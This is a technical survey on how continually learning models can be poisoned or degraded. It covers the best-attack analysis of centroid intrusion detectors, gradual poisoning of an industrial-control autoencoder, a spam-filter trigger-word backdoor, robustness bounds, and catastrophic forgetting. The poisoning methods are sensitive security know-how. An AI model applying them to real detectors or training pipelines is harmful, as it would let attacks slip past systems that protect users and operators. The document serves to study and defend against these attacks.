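# Fragility of models that keep learning online from local data

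## How a model that keeps learning is updated, and what an attacker can reach

Developers train most machine-learning models once, on a fixed collection of data, and then freeze them until a new version is ready. In continual online learning, a model instead keeps changing during use, as data arrive. Spam filters, recommendation feeds, network intrusion detectors and the face recognition on a phone can all work this way. The usual reason is concept drift, which means that the world a model deals with changes after training. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user whose interests shift from one minute to the next, and describes the recommendation system that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, built to keep up. The system trains on a live stream of clicks and likes, and within minutes the updated parameters reach the machines that serve users.

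Learning online from local data also lets outsiders change the model. Anyone who clicks, uploads or sends traffic supplies training data, and often nobody checks it before the model learns from it. How far bad data can shift the model depends first on how the update is calculated.

### The update rule

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, write learners of this kind in one general form:

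θ(t+1) = F(θ(t), z(t))

Here θ(t) are the model's parameters at step t, which may be a single number or billions of network weights, and z(t) are the data that arrive at that step. The update rule F computes the model's next parameters from θ(t) and z(t). F also contains settings that the developer picks.

The most common rule is online gradient descent. A loss function ℓ measures how badly the current parameters fit the new data, and its gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The rule takes a step the other way, with a length that depends on the learning rate η:

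θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇ℓ(θ(t), z(t))

Bose and colleagues illustrate the update with a learner that estimates an average. The loss is ½(z − θ)², where θ is the current estimate and z is the new value. The gradient is θ − z, so with learning rate η the updated estimate is (1 − η)θ + ηz. Suppose a network monitor estimates the normal size of a request at 10 kilobytes, with η = 0.1, and a 12-kilobyte request arrives. The loss is 2 and the gradient is −2, so the estimate rises by 0.2 to 10.2. If someone sends a 1,000-kilobyte request instead, the gradient is −990 and the estimate jumps to 109.

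F treats the second request the same way as the first. A penalty on large parameters, which Bose and colleagues also include in their example, hardly helps within one step. At a penalty strength of 0.5, the estimate still reaches 108.5. Capping every incoming value at 20 before the update works much better, since the estimate then moves only to 11, but the monitor can no longer follow a legitimate change to requests larger than 20.

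### What persists, and how narrow the data are

An update affects a system's later behavior only through what the system stores, and the simplest thing to store is a running statistic. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies intrusion detectors that represent network traffic as points in space, store the average of recent points, and flag anything farther than a radius r from that average. When a new point x replaces an old point x′ in a window of n points, the average c moves to c + (x − x′)/n. One variant stores only the average, so its operator cannot go back and inspect the traffic that shaped it.

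The persistent state in ByteDance's recommender is mainly weights. The system keeps a separate vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each user and each item, alongside a shared neural network. Its frequent updates send out only the embeddings that recent data changed, and it sends out the shared network's weights less often. The training servers save a checkpoint, a copy of the model that engineers can restore, once a day.

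Some systems also keep old examples, because a neural network that trains only on new data tends to lose earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Memento* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that advertising models at Meta trained on a 30-day window can lose more than half of their predictive performance on patterns from six months earlier. The paper's remedy is to retrieve relevant old examples and train on them again. The standard version is a replay buffer, a small store of data from earlier tasks that the learner mixes into current training (*Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, 2025). A bad example that gets into such a store can damage the model more than once, because the model may train on it again.

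Face ID on an iPhone also stores examples, but matches new faces against them directly. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, the phone may add a new representation of the face when a match fails narrowly and the user enters the passcode immediately afterwards. The phone discards this representation after a finite number of matches. A stranger would therefore need the passcode to add a representation this way.

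Written memories are the newest kind of state. Coding agents built on language models can keep notes in a text file, such as the CLAUDE.md file that Claude Code loads at the start of a session. These notes can change the agent's behaviour while its weights stay fixed, so θ(t) has to include the file.

In all these systems, each update uses local data, a narrow slice of what the model will face. The slice can be local in time, like ByteDance's last few minutes of clicks or Meta's 30-day window. It can come from one user or device, as with Face ID, whose data never leave the phone. Or it can be a single batch, as in test-time adaptation, where a trained model adjusts itself to the unlabelled images it is about to classify.

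Updating on a narrow slice of data gives each data point more weight and can also concentrate an attacker's data. Fifty hostile requests among a million in a day are 0.005% of the traffic. If all fifty fall in one batch of a hundred and the system updates on that batch, the attacker controls half of the data in that update.

### Poisoning, evasion and threat models

Poisoning means supplying data meant to make the learner update in a harmful direction. Evasion means altering an input so that the current model misjudges it, without changing the model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a case of evasion in face recognition in which, according to federal prosecutors, a man wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past the identity service ID.me. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, poisoned face recognisers that update their stored template of a user's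 face. They crafted a series of intermediate samples between the attacker's face and the victim's, each close enough for the system to accept and learn from, until it accepted the attacker as well as the legitimate user. When the attacker had full knowledge of the system, the attack succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten injected samples.

NIST assigns poisoning to the training stage and evasion to the deployment stage. In continual online learning the two stages overlap, so one input can do both. For example, a spam message that gets past the filter today may count as normal mail in tonight's update. The attacker also needs less access. Kloft and Laskov point out that an attacker can poison an online detector with only permission to "append" data, which anyone who can send traffic to the server already has.

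Theoretical work still treats evasion and poisoning as separate problems. *Robust Online Learning* (2026), for instance, bounds the mistakes of a learner that classifies perturbed inputs but afterwards sees each clean input and its true label. Those bounds cover evasion but would not apply if an attacker had falsified the labels.

Any claim about resistance to poisoning assumes a threat model, a description of what the attacker can do. Part of the threat model is ν, the fraction of incoming data that the attacker controls. Bose and colleagues model each data point as coming independently from the attacker with probability ν and otherwise from the honest population.

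A threat model must also state what the attacker knows. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge beyond the ability to send queries, and gray-box if it falls in between. Kloft and Laskov assume full knowledge. For intrusion detection, they justify this by noting that an attacker who can eavesdrop on the same traffic can compute nearly the same average. When a model keeps learning, it also matters whether the attacker can observe its updates. An adaptive attacker uses each new version to choose the next data point, whereas a static attacker has to prepare all the poisoned data in advance.

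An attacker may also be limited in what each data point can contain. The learner may reject outliers or rescale its inputs, and in what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, the attacker does not control the labels. How far an attacker can move the model with a given share of the data depends on these limits. In the network monitor example, if honest requests average μ and a fraction ν of requests are hostile, each of size z, the monitor's estimate settles on average at (1 − ν)μ + νz. With μ = 10, ν = 5% and hostile requests at a cap of 20, the estimate is 10.5. With a cap of 1,000, the same 5% of traffic raises it to 59.5.

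Finally, the attacker's goal may be general damage, such as making a spam filter so unreliable that people switch it off, or one chosen error, such as letting a particular exploit pass as normal traffic. The second kind of attack is harder to notice because average accuracy can stay high.

### Regret and what it leaves out

Online learning has had a theory of hostile data for decades, and its central measure is regret. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, defines it as the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed decision in hindsight:

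Regret(T) = Σ ℓ(θ(t), z(t)) − min over u of Σ ℓ(u, z(t))

Both sums run over the T steps, and u is any fixed model. If the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), gradients have length at most G, and any two permitted parameter settings are at most D apart, online gradient descent keeps regret to the order of GD√T. Average regret per step therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, even if an adversary picks the losses.

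That does not guarantee robustness, because both sums use the data that the learner received. With η = 1, the monitor's estimate is always the last value it received. Honest requests stay at 10, but from the second step on, an attacker replaces them with slightly larger ones.

| Step | Estimate | Value received | Honest value | Loss on received value | Loss on honest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
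| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 13 | 14 | 10 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | | | | 2 | 7 |

The best fixed estimate for the received values is 12, with a total loss of 5. The learner's total loss was 2, so its regret is 2 − 5 = −3, and it did better than every fixed estimate because it followed the poisoned values closely. On the honest values, a fixed estimate of 10 would have lost nothing, while the learner lost 7. Its next estimate is 14.

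The attacker in this example controls four values out of five, but a far smaller share can be enough. In *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, Zhang and Cutkosky (2025) ran a standard learner with unbounded parameters for 400 rounds and reversed the sign of the gradient in 20 of them. The learner's estimate moved exponentially away from the correct value.

Low regret can help an attacker. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) considers bandit learners, which choose one of several options in each round and see only the loss of the option they chose. The attacker wants the learner to choose one option, say a product, in nearly every round. In the simplest version, the attacker leaves that product's losses alone and raises the observed loss of every other option to the maximum. The product is then the best choice in the data the learner sees, so an algorithm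 with low regret must converge on it. If regret grows as T^α, the learner picks something else in at most MT^α/ρ rounds on average, where M is a constant of the algorithm and ρ is the smallest gap between the product's loss and the maximum. With illustrative values of M = 10, ρ = 0.5 and α = ½, that is at most 20,000 rounds in a million. A learner with a better regret rate (a smaller α) converges on the product sooner, so the attacker has to alter fewer losses.

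Regret has a further weakness when the adversary reacts to the learner. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) describes an adversary that imposes the maximum loss in every later round if the learner's first choice is option A, whatever the learner does next. Any other first choice would have led to no loss. A learner that starts with A still has zero regret, because regret compares its choices with the alternatives under the same losses, and under those losses every option does equally badly. The paper's alternative measure, policy regret, compares the learner with what would have happened had it played differently from the start. No bandit algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds against an adversary with unlimited memory, but this is possible when the adversary remembers only a bounded number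 of rounds. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses the same measure for opponents who respond to the learner's last few strategies.

For poisoning, the more direct repair is to count losses on honest data only. Zhang and Cutkosky bound the regret on these true losses when the parameters stay in a set of diameter D and no corruption changes a gradient by more than G. It is at most the regret bound on the received data plus kGD, where k is roughly the number of corrupted rounds. *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers* (van Erven, Sachs and colleagues, 2021) allows corruptions of any size. Its learner skips rounds with suspiciously large gradients. The regret bound again has an extra term proportional to k, and the paper proves that in general no method can do better.

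The learner can tolerate about √T corrupted rounds out of T with little extra loss. That is 100 rounds in 10,000 (1%), or 1,000 in a million (0.1%). An attacker who controls a constant share ν of the rounds corrupts k = νT of them, and the extra loss per round does not shrink as the learner keeps running. That loss is still limited to about νGD per round, a limit that ordinary regret does not provide.

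### What a robustness guarantee has to state

A robustness guarantee is a proved limit on the harm that any attacker within stated constraints can do. Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments cannot provide one, because they cover only the attacks that someone tried, not all the attacks that could happen. They instead formalise the learner and the attacker, state the attacker's constraints, work out the best possible attack and bound its effect.

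Suppose the network monitor again uses η = 0.1 and caps every value at 20, honest requests average 10, and each request independently has a 5% chance of being hostile. The average incoming value is then at most 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.5. Each update moves the expected estimate a tenth of the way towards that average, so no attacker, however well informed or adaptive, can hold the expected estimate above 10.5 in the long run.

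Every condition in that statement is needed, including independence. Suppose the attacker still sends 20 of the 400 requests (5%), but sends them in a row. The estimate then climbs from 10 to about 18.8 before honest traffic begins to pull it back. A guarantee must therefore state how the attacker's requests may bunch in time, and whether the limit applies to the long-run average or to the model at every moment. It must also state the order of moves. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes a weak adversary, who must set the corruption for every option before the learner picks one, from a strong adversary, who sets it after seeing the learner's choice and the true reward. The paper gives the strong adversary a total corruption budget and scores the learner on the clean rewards.

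## Why a learner that discards old data is easy to move

Kloft and Laskov study an intrusion detector that accepts any point within a radius r of a running average c. It is simple enough that a few lines of algebra give the best poisoning attack and its effect. The detector updates c using only the points it accepts, and the ball of accepted points moves with c. The radius stays fixed because operators usually set it by hand after inspecting false alarms, and because a detector that learned its own radius would give an attacker a second thing to poison.

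The attacker's exploit, a request that makes the server run harmful code, starts outside the ball. The attacker sends harmless-looking requests that drag the ball towards the exploit until the ball covers it. Kloft and Laskov measure progress as a displacement D, the distance the centre has moved towards the exploit, in radii. An exploit that starts 1.5 radii from the centre gets through once D reaches 0.5.

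### The best attack, with and without full memory

A hostile point outside the ball is wasted, because the detector does not learn from it. Inside the ball, a point pulls the average harder the farther it lies from the centre. The best hostile point is therefore on the edge of the ball, in the direction of the exploit:

x = c + ra

Here a is the unit vector from the centre towards the exploit. Each such point moves the ball, so the attacker can place the next one slightly farther out.

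If the detector starts with n clean points and keeps everything it accepts, the first hostile point has a weight of 1/(n + 1) in the average, the second 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i hostile points the displacement is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

To reach displacement D, the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, which grows exponentially with D. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph published this result in 2006. The textbook chapter *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) credits that paper and earlier work by Nelson with the first analysis of such attacks.

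Kloft and Laskov then asked what happens when the detector has a fixed window of n points and drops something each time it learns. Every hostile point now has a weight of 1/n, however many came before it, and the displacement is simply

D = i/n

With n = 1,000, the attacker needs roughly these numbers of points:

| Displacement in radii | Full memory | Window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
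| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

A learner that keeps all its data takes about 30 times as much effort to move 5 radii as one that discards old data, but only 10% more effort to move 0.18 radii. The smaller distance is the realistic one, since none of the twenty real exploits that Kloft and Laskov tested lay more than 0.18 radii outside the ball.

A detector is also easier to move if it retrains more often. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, considers a full-memory detector that retrains only T times during the attack. All the hostile points in one batch must then fit inside the ball as it stood at the last retraining. To move the centre of n stored points by D radii, the attacker needs at least n[(1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1] points. For 1,000 stored points and a shift of 2 radii, this is 15,000 points over four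 retrainings and about 8,300 over ten, and the number falls towards 6,389 as retraining becomes more frequent.

Nelson himself points out that the more data a full-memory detector accumulates, the less it can follow honest changes. Suppose normal traffic shifts by little enough that the detector still accepts it. A full-memory detector with n stored points needs 9n new ones before its average has covered 90% of the shift. It then holds 10n points, so the next shift will take 90n. A detector that gives every new point a weight of 1/n covers 90% of each shift in about 2.3n points. Adapting quickly is the reason for learning online, and Kloft and Laskov conclude that the exponential bound is of little practical use.

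### Which old point to discard

A detector with a fixed window needs a rule for which data to drop, and Kloft and Laskov compare four. The simplest, for the variant that stores only the average, removes a copy of that average. The displacement under this rule is exactly D = i/n. Removing a random stored point gives the same displacement in expectation.

Removing the oldest point also fails, because the attacker's choices do not affect which point leaves next. Once a sustained attack has filled the window with hostile points, each new one lies a radius ahead of the centre, and the one it replaces lies about a radius behind. The centre then moves about 2/n radii per point, twice as fast as under the first rule.

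The fourth rule looks more promising. It removes the stored point nearest to the new one, which keeps the stored data diverse. A hostile point at the edge of the ball can replace only its closest neighbour, and if that neighbour is already near the edge, the average hardly moves. The attacker does best by finding, for each stored point, the best position from which a new point would replace it, and choosing the one that moves the average furthest in the desired direction.

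Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack on 100 stored points drawn from a Gaussian distribution, in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions. They sent 500 hostile points in each run and averaged the results over ten runs. The centre moved at a steady rate in every case. This rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of dimensions and levelled off once there were more dimensions than stored points. In low dimensions, the displacement was comparable to that of a detector with full memory, but in high dimensions this rule was less secure than dropping the average.

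A learner that discards old data is easy to move because neighbours are far apart in high-dimensional space. The typical gap between n points is proportional to (1/n)^(1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. For 100 points, this factor is 0.1 in two dimensions and 0.95 in 100, so replacing even the nearest neighbour in high-dimensional space moves the average a long way.

Kloft and Laskov represent each web request by the three-byte sequences it contains, which gives 256³, or about 16.8 million, dimensions. Most of these carry little information, but it still takes about 250 dimensions to capture 99% of the variation in their data. They attacked a nearest-point detector that stored 250 real requests, using each of the twenty exploits as a target. An attacker can only use points that some real string of bytes produces, so the attack relies on approximations, which cut its speed to about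 half of i/n. The attacks still succeeded after replacing between 2% and 35% of the stored requests, or about 5 to 88 of them.

### How honest traffic limits the attack

All of these figures assume that every new point comes from the attacker. In a working system honest traffic keeps arriving too, and it pulls the average back. Suppose that a fraction ν of the points are hostile and that the centre has moved by D. A hostile point moves it forward by 1/n. An honest point lies, on average, at the original centre, so it moves the centre back by D/n. The expected change per point is

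[ν − (1 − ν)D]/n

This is zero when D = ν/(1 − ν). At that displacement the two forces balance, and the attacker can get no further. If the centre starts at zero displacement, its expected displacement after i points, counting honest and hostile ones together, is

E[D] = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i] × ν/(1 − ν)

The term in square brackets rises from 0 towards 1, so the expected displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν), however long the attack lasts. This limit is about 0.05 radii for an attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic, 0.25 radii at 20% and one radius at 50%.

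The window size n affects how quickly the centre approaches the limit, but not the limit itself. At a 20% share, the centre covers 90% of the distance after about 2,900 points with a window of 1,000, and after about 29,000 with a window of 10,000. A learner that keeps all its data approaches the same limit, and would take about 16,800 points to cover 90% of the distance if it started from 1,000 clean points. Against an attacker who has a constant share and can wait indefinitely, a longer memory therefore only slows the shift and reduces random fluctuations around the expected path.

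The limit would be lower if the accepted region were fixed, so that the detector learned only from points within r of the original centre. The limit would then be ν radii. For a 20% share, that is 0.2 radii, not much better than the 0.25 with a moving region. For a 90% share, a fixed region would limit the attacker to 0.9 radii, while a moving one allows 9. However, a fixed region also stops the detector from following honest traffic that leaves it.

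The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The detector starts from clean data.
- Each new point is hostile with probability ν, independently of the others, which rules out bursts.
- Honest points are independent of each other, and their average stays at the original centre.
- The detector accepts every honest point, however far the ball has moved.

The assumption about the honest average is awkward, because detectors learn online to keep up with drift in honest traffic. If that traffic drifts towards the exploit, the drift adds to the movement the attacker causes. The last assumption fails during a successful attack, because the ball moves away from some of the honest traffic. The detector then rejects honest points that would have pulled the centre back, which speeds up the attack.

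### Stopping when false alarms rise

Kloft and Laskov turn this failure into a warning sign. If the attack makes the detector reject honest requests, the false-alarm rate rises. They add a rule that when this rate exceeds a threshold α, the system restores a safe earlier state and temporarily switches off learning. The expected displacement is then at most

[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With ν = 20% and α = 0.5%, the limit is 0.256 radii, barely above the simpler model's 0.25. With α = 5%, it is 0.316. The proof now allows the detector to reject some honest points, but it requires honest traffic to be spread symmetrically around the original centre along the attacker's chosen direction. Otherwise, the resets themselves could shift the average towards the exploit.

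If the threshold is too low, the rule keeps learning switched off most of the time, and if it is too high, an attack can slip through. Kloft and Laskov mixed hostile requests into normal ones in varying proportions, recorded the highest false-alarm rate over 10,000 steps, and chose 0.5% as a reasonable threshold. They suggest that operators keep new traffic out of training, for instance for 24 hours, until they have a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate. Someone still has to determine which alarms are false. An attacker who cannot reach the exploit may also settle for tripping the rule repeatedly, which would keep the detector from adapting.

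The tests used web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute, Fraunhofer FIRST, and 69 attack samples from 20 exploits in Metasploit, a standard toolkit for testing security. Kloft and Laskov set the radius so that the detector flagged 0.1% of normal requests, and measured how far outside the ball each exploit lay. Rearranging the limit gives the smallest share of traffic that an attacker needs:

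ν ≥ D/(1 + D)

The nearest exploit lay 0.058 radii outside the ball and the farthest 0.179, so the critical shares of traffic ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Simulated attacks agreed closely with these predictions. The attack failed with 4.5% of the traffic and succeeded with 6% for the nearest exploit, and failed with 14% and succeeded with 16% for the farthest.

These results confirm the formula but are only partly reassuring. An attacker with 20% of the traffic could get all twenty exploits past the detector, because the limit at that share, 0.25 radii, exceeds every distance in the test. The attack also takes fewer requests on a quieter site. To make up 5.5% of the traffic, an attacker would need about 58,000 requests a day on a site with a million honest ones, but only 58 on a site with 1,000. Kloft and Laskov do not consider a limit on the attacker's share sufficient protection and recommend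 combining it with the false-alarm rule.

### Tracking speed and resistance

When the detector drops a copy of its average, its update is c + (x − c)/n. This is the network monitor's running-average rule from the previous section, with a learning rate of η = 1/n. The same learning rate therefore sets how fast the detector follows honest changes, how much random noise it picks up and how fast an attacker can move it.

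Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, analyses the first two effects for a broad class of learners that follow a moving target with a constant η. The total squared error has one part that comes from noise and grows with η, and another that comes from lagging behind the target and shrinks as η grows. In the simplest case, with independent noise and a target that stands still, the variance of the estimate settles at η/(2 − η) times the variance of the data. Kloft and Laskov's results supply the last two rows of this comparison:

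| | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points needed to cover 90% of an honest shift | 22 | 230 | 2,300 |
| Variance of the estimate, as a share of the data's variance | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Points needed to move the centre 2 radii, if the attacker sends all of them | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Limit on displacement for an attacker with 20% of the traffic, in radii | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

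Reducing η by a factor of ten makes the attacker ten times slower, but it also slows the detector's response to genuine change by the same factor. The noise figures are too low for real traffic, where one unusual minute tends to follow another. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.9, Khodadadian's formula gives a variance about 17 times as large at η = 0.01 as it does for uncorrelated errors.

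For honest data there is a best compromise. In the simplest case, with noise variance σ² and a target whose squared movements add up to W over T steps, Khodadadian's error bound is lowest at

η = (2W/(σ²T))^(1/3)

For Gaussian noise and moderate drift, no other method can reduce the resulting worst-case error by more than a constant factor, even if it sees future data. But this compromise does not account for attackers. The learning rate η doubles when squared movement increases eightfold, so a system that tunes η to the drift it observes could learn faster during an attack, when it should learn more slowly.

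The conflict remains even when a learner forgets old data in a more refined way. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) describes a fixed window of recent data as the natural way to balance noise against lag, and offers a method that achieves optimal error rates without an explicit window. But if an attacker can send exactly the data that a genuine change would produce, any learner that follows the genuine change will follow the attacker equally fast, because its inputs are the same. To tell the two apart, the learner needs more information, such as who sent the data or a trusted sample of normal traffic.

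The operator can also adjust the radius. The farthest exploit in the tests lay 1.179 radii from the centre. If the operator shrinks the radius by 10%, the same exploit lies 1.31 of the new radii away, and the attacker's critical share rises from 15.2% to about 24%, but more honest requests near the edge set off alarms. Shrinking the radius does not slow tracking as long as the detector still accepts the changed traffic, and it works best where honest data sit well inside the ball.

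### What carries over to neural networks

Kloft and Laskov show that the analysis also holds when a fixed function first maps each input to a list of features, even a very long one, and the detector averages those features. The accepted region then need not be a ball in the original data and can have a complicated boundary. The attacker may also be weaker than the theory assumes, because there may be no real input that maps to the ideal hostile point. The output of a frozen neural network is a fixed function of its input, so the ν/(1 − ν) limit would apply to a running average of such outputs if the other assumptions hold.

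The result does not extend to a network whose weights change with each update, because the proof relies on two properties that such a network may lack. One is that each accepted point can move the centre by at most r/n. In a neural network, the size of an update depends on the gradient, which can be large even for an input that looks normal, unless the developer limits it.

Honest data may not pull a model back after an attacker has moved it, even if the model is a simple linear spam filter. Suppose the filter has one weight per word and learns by gradient descent from mail that it or its users have accepted as normal. An attacker sends harmless messages that all contain an invented word. The gradient for that word's weight is zero for every message without the word, so honest mail never corrects the weight, even if it makes up 999 of every 1,000 messages. The attacker can later add the word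 to real spam. A large network can have many directions in which its parameters can move, changing its behaviour on the attacker's inputs but not on honest data. Bose and colleagues have proved limits against attackers who adapt to each update, for averages and linear classifiers, but only where each update also pulls the parameters back towards a fixed point.

The gradual attack itself carries over, as Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. Their detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses recent sensor readings and then reconstructs them. It raises an alarm when the reconstruction error stays above a threshold, and it retrains periodically on readings that caused no alarm. The attacker controls one sensor and knows exactly how the detector works. They might want to report a low water level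 while a tank is full, so that the tank overflows.

Their simpler attack moves the false reading towards its target in the largest steps that set off no alarm, and the network retrains after each step. This corresponds to placing points on the edge of the ball. The researchers tried it on seven attacks based on data from a water treatment testbed in Singapore. When the network examined two consecutive readings at a time, all seven succeeded, after 1 to 11 poisoned samples. With 30 readings at a time, six succeeded, after 5 to 39 samples.

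The defences also resemble those for the simpler detector. Lowering the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 meant the attacker needed more samples and made many attacks fail, much as a smaller radius would. The threshold could go as low as 0.05 on this dataset without causing false alarms. In most experiments the network retrained on the newest poisoned sample and the last part of the training data. Mixing in randomly chosen older data instead forced the attacker to use more samples but did not change the overall findings.

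In a centroid detector, a more distant target always takes more effort to reach, but this relation did not hold here. In tests on artificial wave-shaped signals, larger changes usually took more poisoned samples, but the very largest took slightly fewer. The researchers suggest that at that size the false signal had begun to resemble the normal peak of the wave.

By contrast, an earlier study, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), found that the same type of detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the data from the same testbed. The later study lacked the true sensor values behind the recorded attacks, so it simulated its seven attacks by altering normal recordings, which may explain part of the difference. There is little other evidence to settle the matter, and *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that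 poisoning of such detectors has received much less direct study than evasion.

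## How updates overfit local data when nobody is attacking

Data that nobody has tampered with can also damage a model that keeps learning. Many rules can fit a narrow set of data equally well, and an update may teach the model a wrong one.

Suppose a model predicts y as w1·x1 + w2·x2. The true rule is y = x1, and the model starts with the correct weights, (1, 0). For a while, every input has x1 = x2, and a temporary quirk doubles the output, so y = 2·x1. At the input (1, 1), the model predicts 1, but the observed value is 2. With the same squared-error loss as in the network monitor example, the gradient is (−1, −1), so gradient descent raises both weights equally. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first update gives (1.1, 0.1), and each further update removes a fifth of the remaining error. The weights approach (1.5, 0.5), where the local error is zero.

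| Input | True value | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), during the quirk | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1), after the quirk | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The updates introduced errors on inputs that never appeared during the quirk, such as (0, 1), even though (1.5, 0.5) is the smallest change to the original weights that fits the local data.

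Whether the model recovers depends on the data that arrives next. If x1 and x2 vary independently and y = x1 again, the weights return to (1, 0). If x2 stays at zero, w1 returns to 1 but w2 stays at 0.5, like the weight of the invented word in the spam filter example, and the error doesn't affect predictions until x2 is nonzero again.

### Streams in which neighbouring data look alike

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, works best when each batch is a fair sample of all the data. In a live stream, neighbouring data points tend to resemble each other, and so do their gradients. The errors in 100 successive gradients move the weights by about 10 step lengths if they are independent, because they mostly cancel, but by 100 if they all point the same way.

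*Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients* (2025) reports that when a network trains on video in order, consecutive gradients are highly correlated, which harms training. It proposes learning only from the part of each gradient that is at right angles to earlier ones. This removes repetition but can also remove useful information. In the linear example, every gradient lies along the same line, so a strict version of this rule would stop learning after one update, even if the doubling were permanent.

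Correlation also makes a batch less informative than the same number of independent samples. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) expresses this as an effective batch size, the number of independent samples that would give an equally noisy gradient. If neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.9 that fades geometrically with distance, a batch of 64 averages out noise only about as well as four independent samples.

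*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) tested image classifiers on a stream of small photographs in ten categories, with a few categories dominating each batch. The photographs were corrupted with noise, blur and other distortions. A model that never adapted misclassified 43.5% of them. Three adaptation methods, CoTTA, EATA and ROID, had error rates of 73% to 82% on the first pass. A fourth, RoTTA, which draws its updates from a small memory balanced across categories, had an error rate of 24.6%.

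One cause is batch normalisation, a type of network layer that rescales its inputs using the average and spread of the current batch. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that these statistics become unreliable when a batch is very small, mixes several kinds of corruption or contains mostly one category. Networks that normalise each image separately were more stable in the paper's tests but still failed in some cases.

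The damage varies a lot between settings. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports that, with the same correlation parameter on corrupted photographs in 1,000 categories, ROID's accuracy fell only from 48.6% to 48.3%.

Correlation between successive examples can even help a learner that exploits it. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) studies functions of d binary inputs that depend on only k of them. When the inputs change gradually, a learner can compare successive examples to find which inputs matter, though the standard update rule does not do this. The paper proves that, for any fixed k, a small network with a loss suited to such comparisons needs a number of samples roughly proportional to d.

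### Catastrophic forgetting

In the linear example, the model forgot because it learned something that was only temporarily true. A network can also forget when it learns something permanently true from new data, because the old and new tasks share the same weights and the loss on the new data does not measure performance on the old tasks.

Language models forget in this way too. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes a model that reads a passage, writes its own training examples about it and updates its weights on them. Its performance on earlier passages gradually declined as new ones arrived. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested several methods of adding cultural knowledge to a model one item at a time. Accuracy had dropped sharply by 50 edits, and for two of the methods it was close to zero at 250. In a test of one final model, the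 methods that fine-tune its weights scored much better on the latest quarter of edits than on the earliest, which suggests forgetting. Another method did equally badly on both, probably because the accumulated edits interfered with each other.

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of language models during further training and found that forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings of tokens that were rare in the new text. An output embedding is the list of numbers the model uses to compute the score of one possible next token. Each training step pushes down the scores of all tokens except the correct one, so a token that never appears only has its score pushed down. The standard optimiser also scales up small gradients, so even slight pushes can add up.

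In tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, a one-line change to the optimiser removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings. The eighth was unstable. Repairing the embeddings after training recovered less than 5%, so the protection has to act during the updates.

How much a model forgets also depends on whether it generated the training data itself. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given answers, while on-policy reinforcement learning trains it on rewards for its own attempts. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that on-policy training causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same performance on a new task. The paper attributes this to a smaller KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with on-policy data, but the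 correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, which would account for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting.

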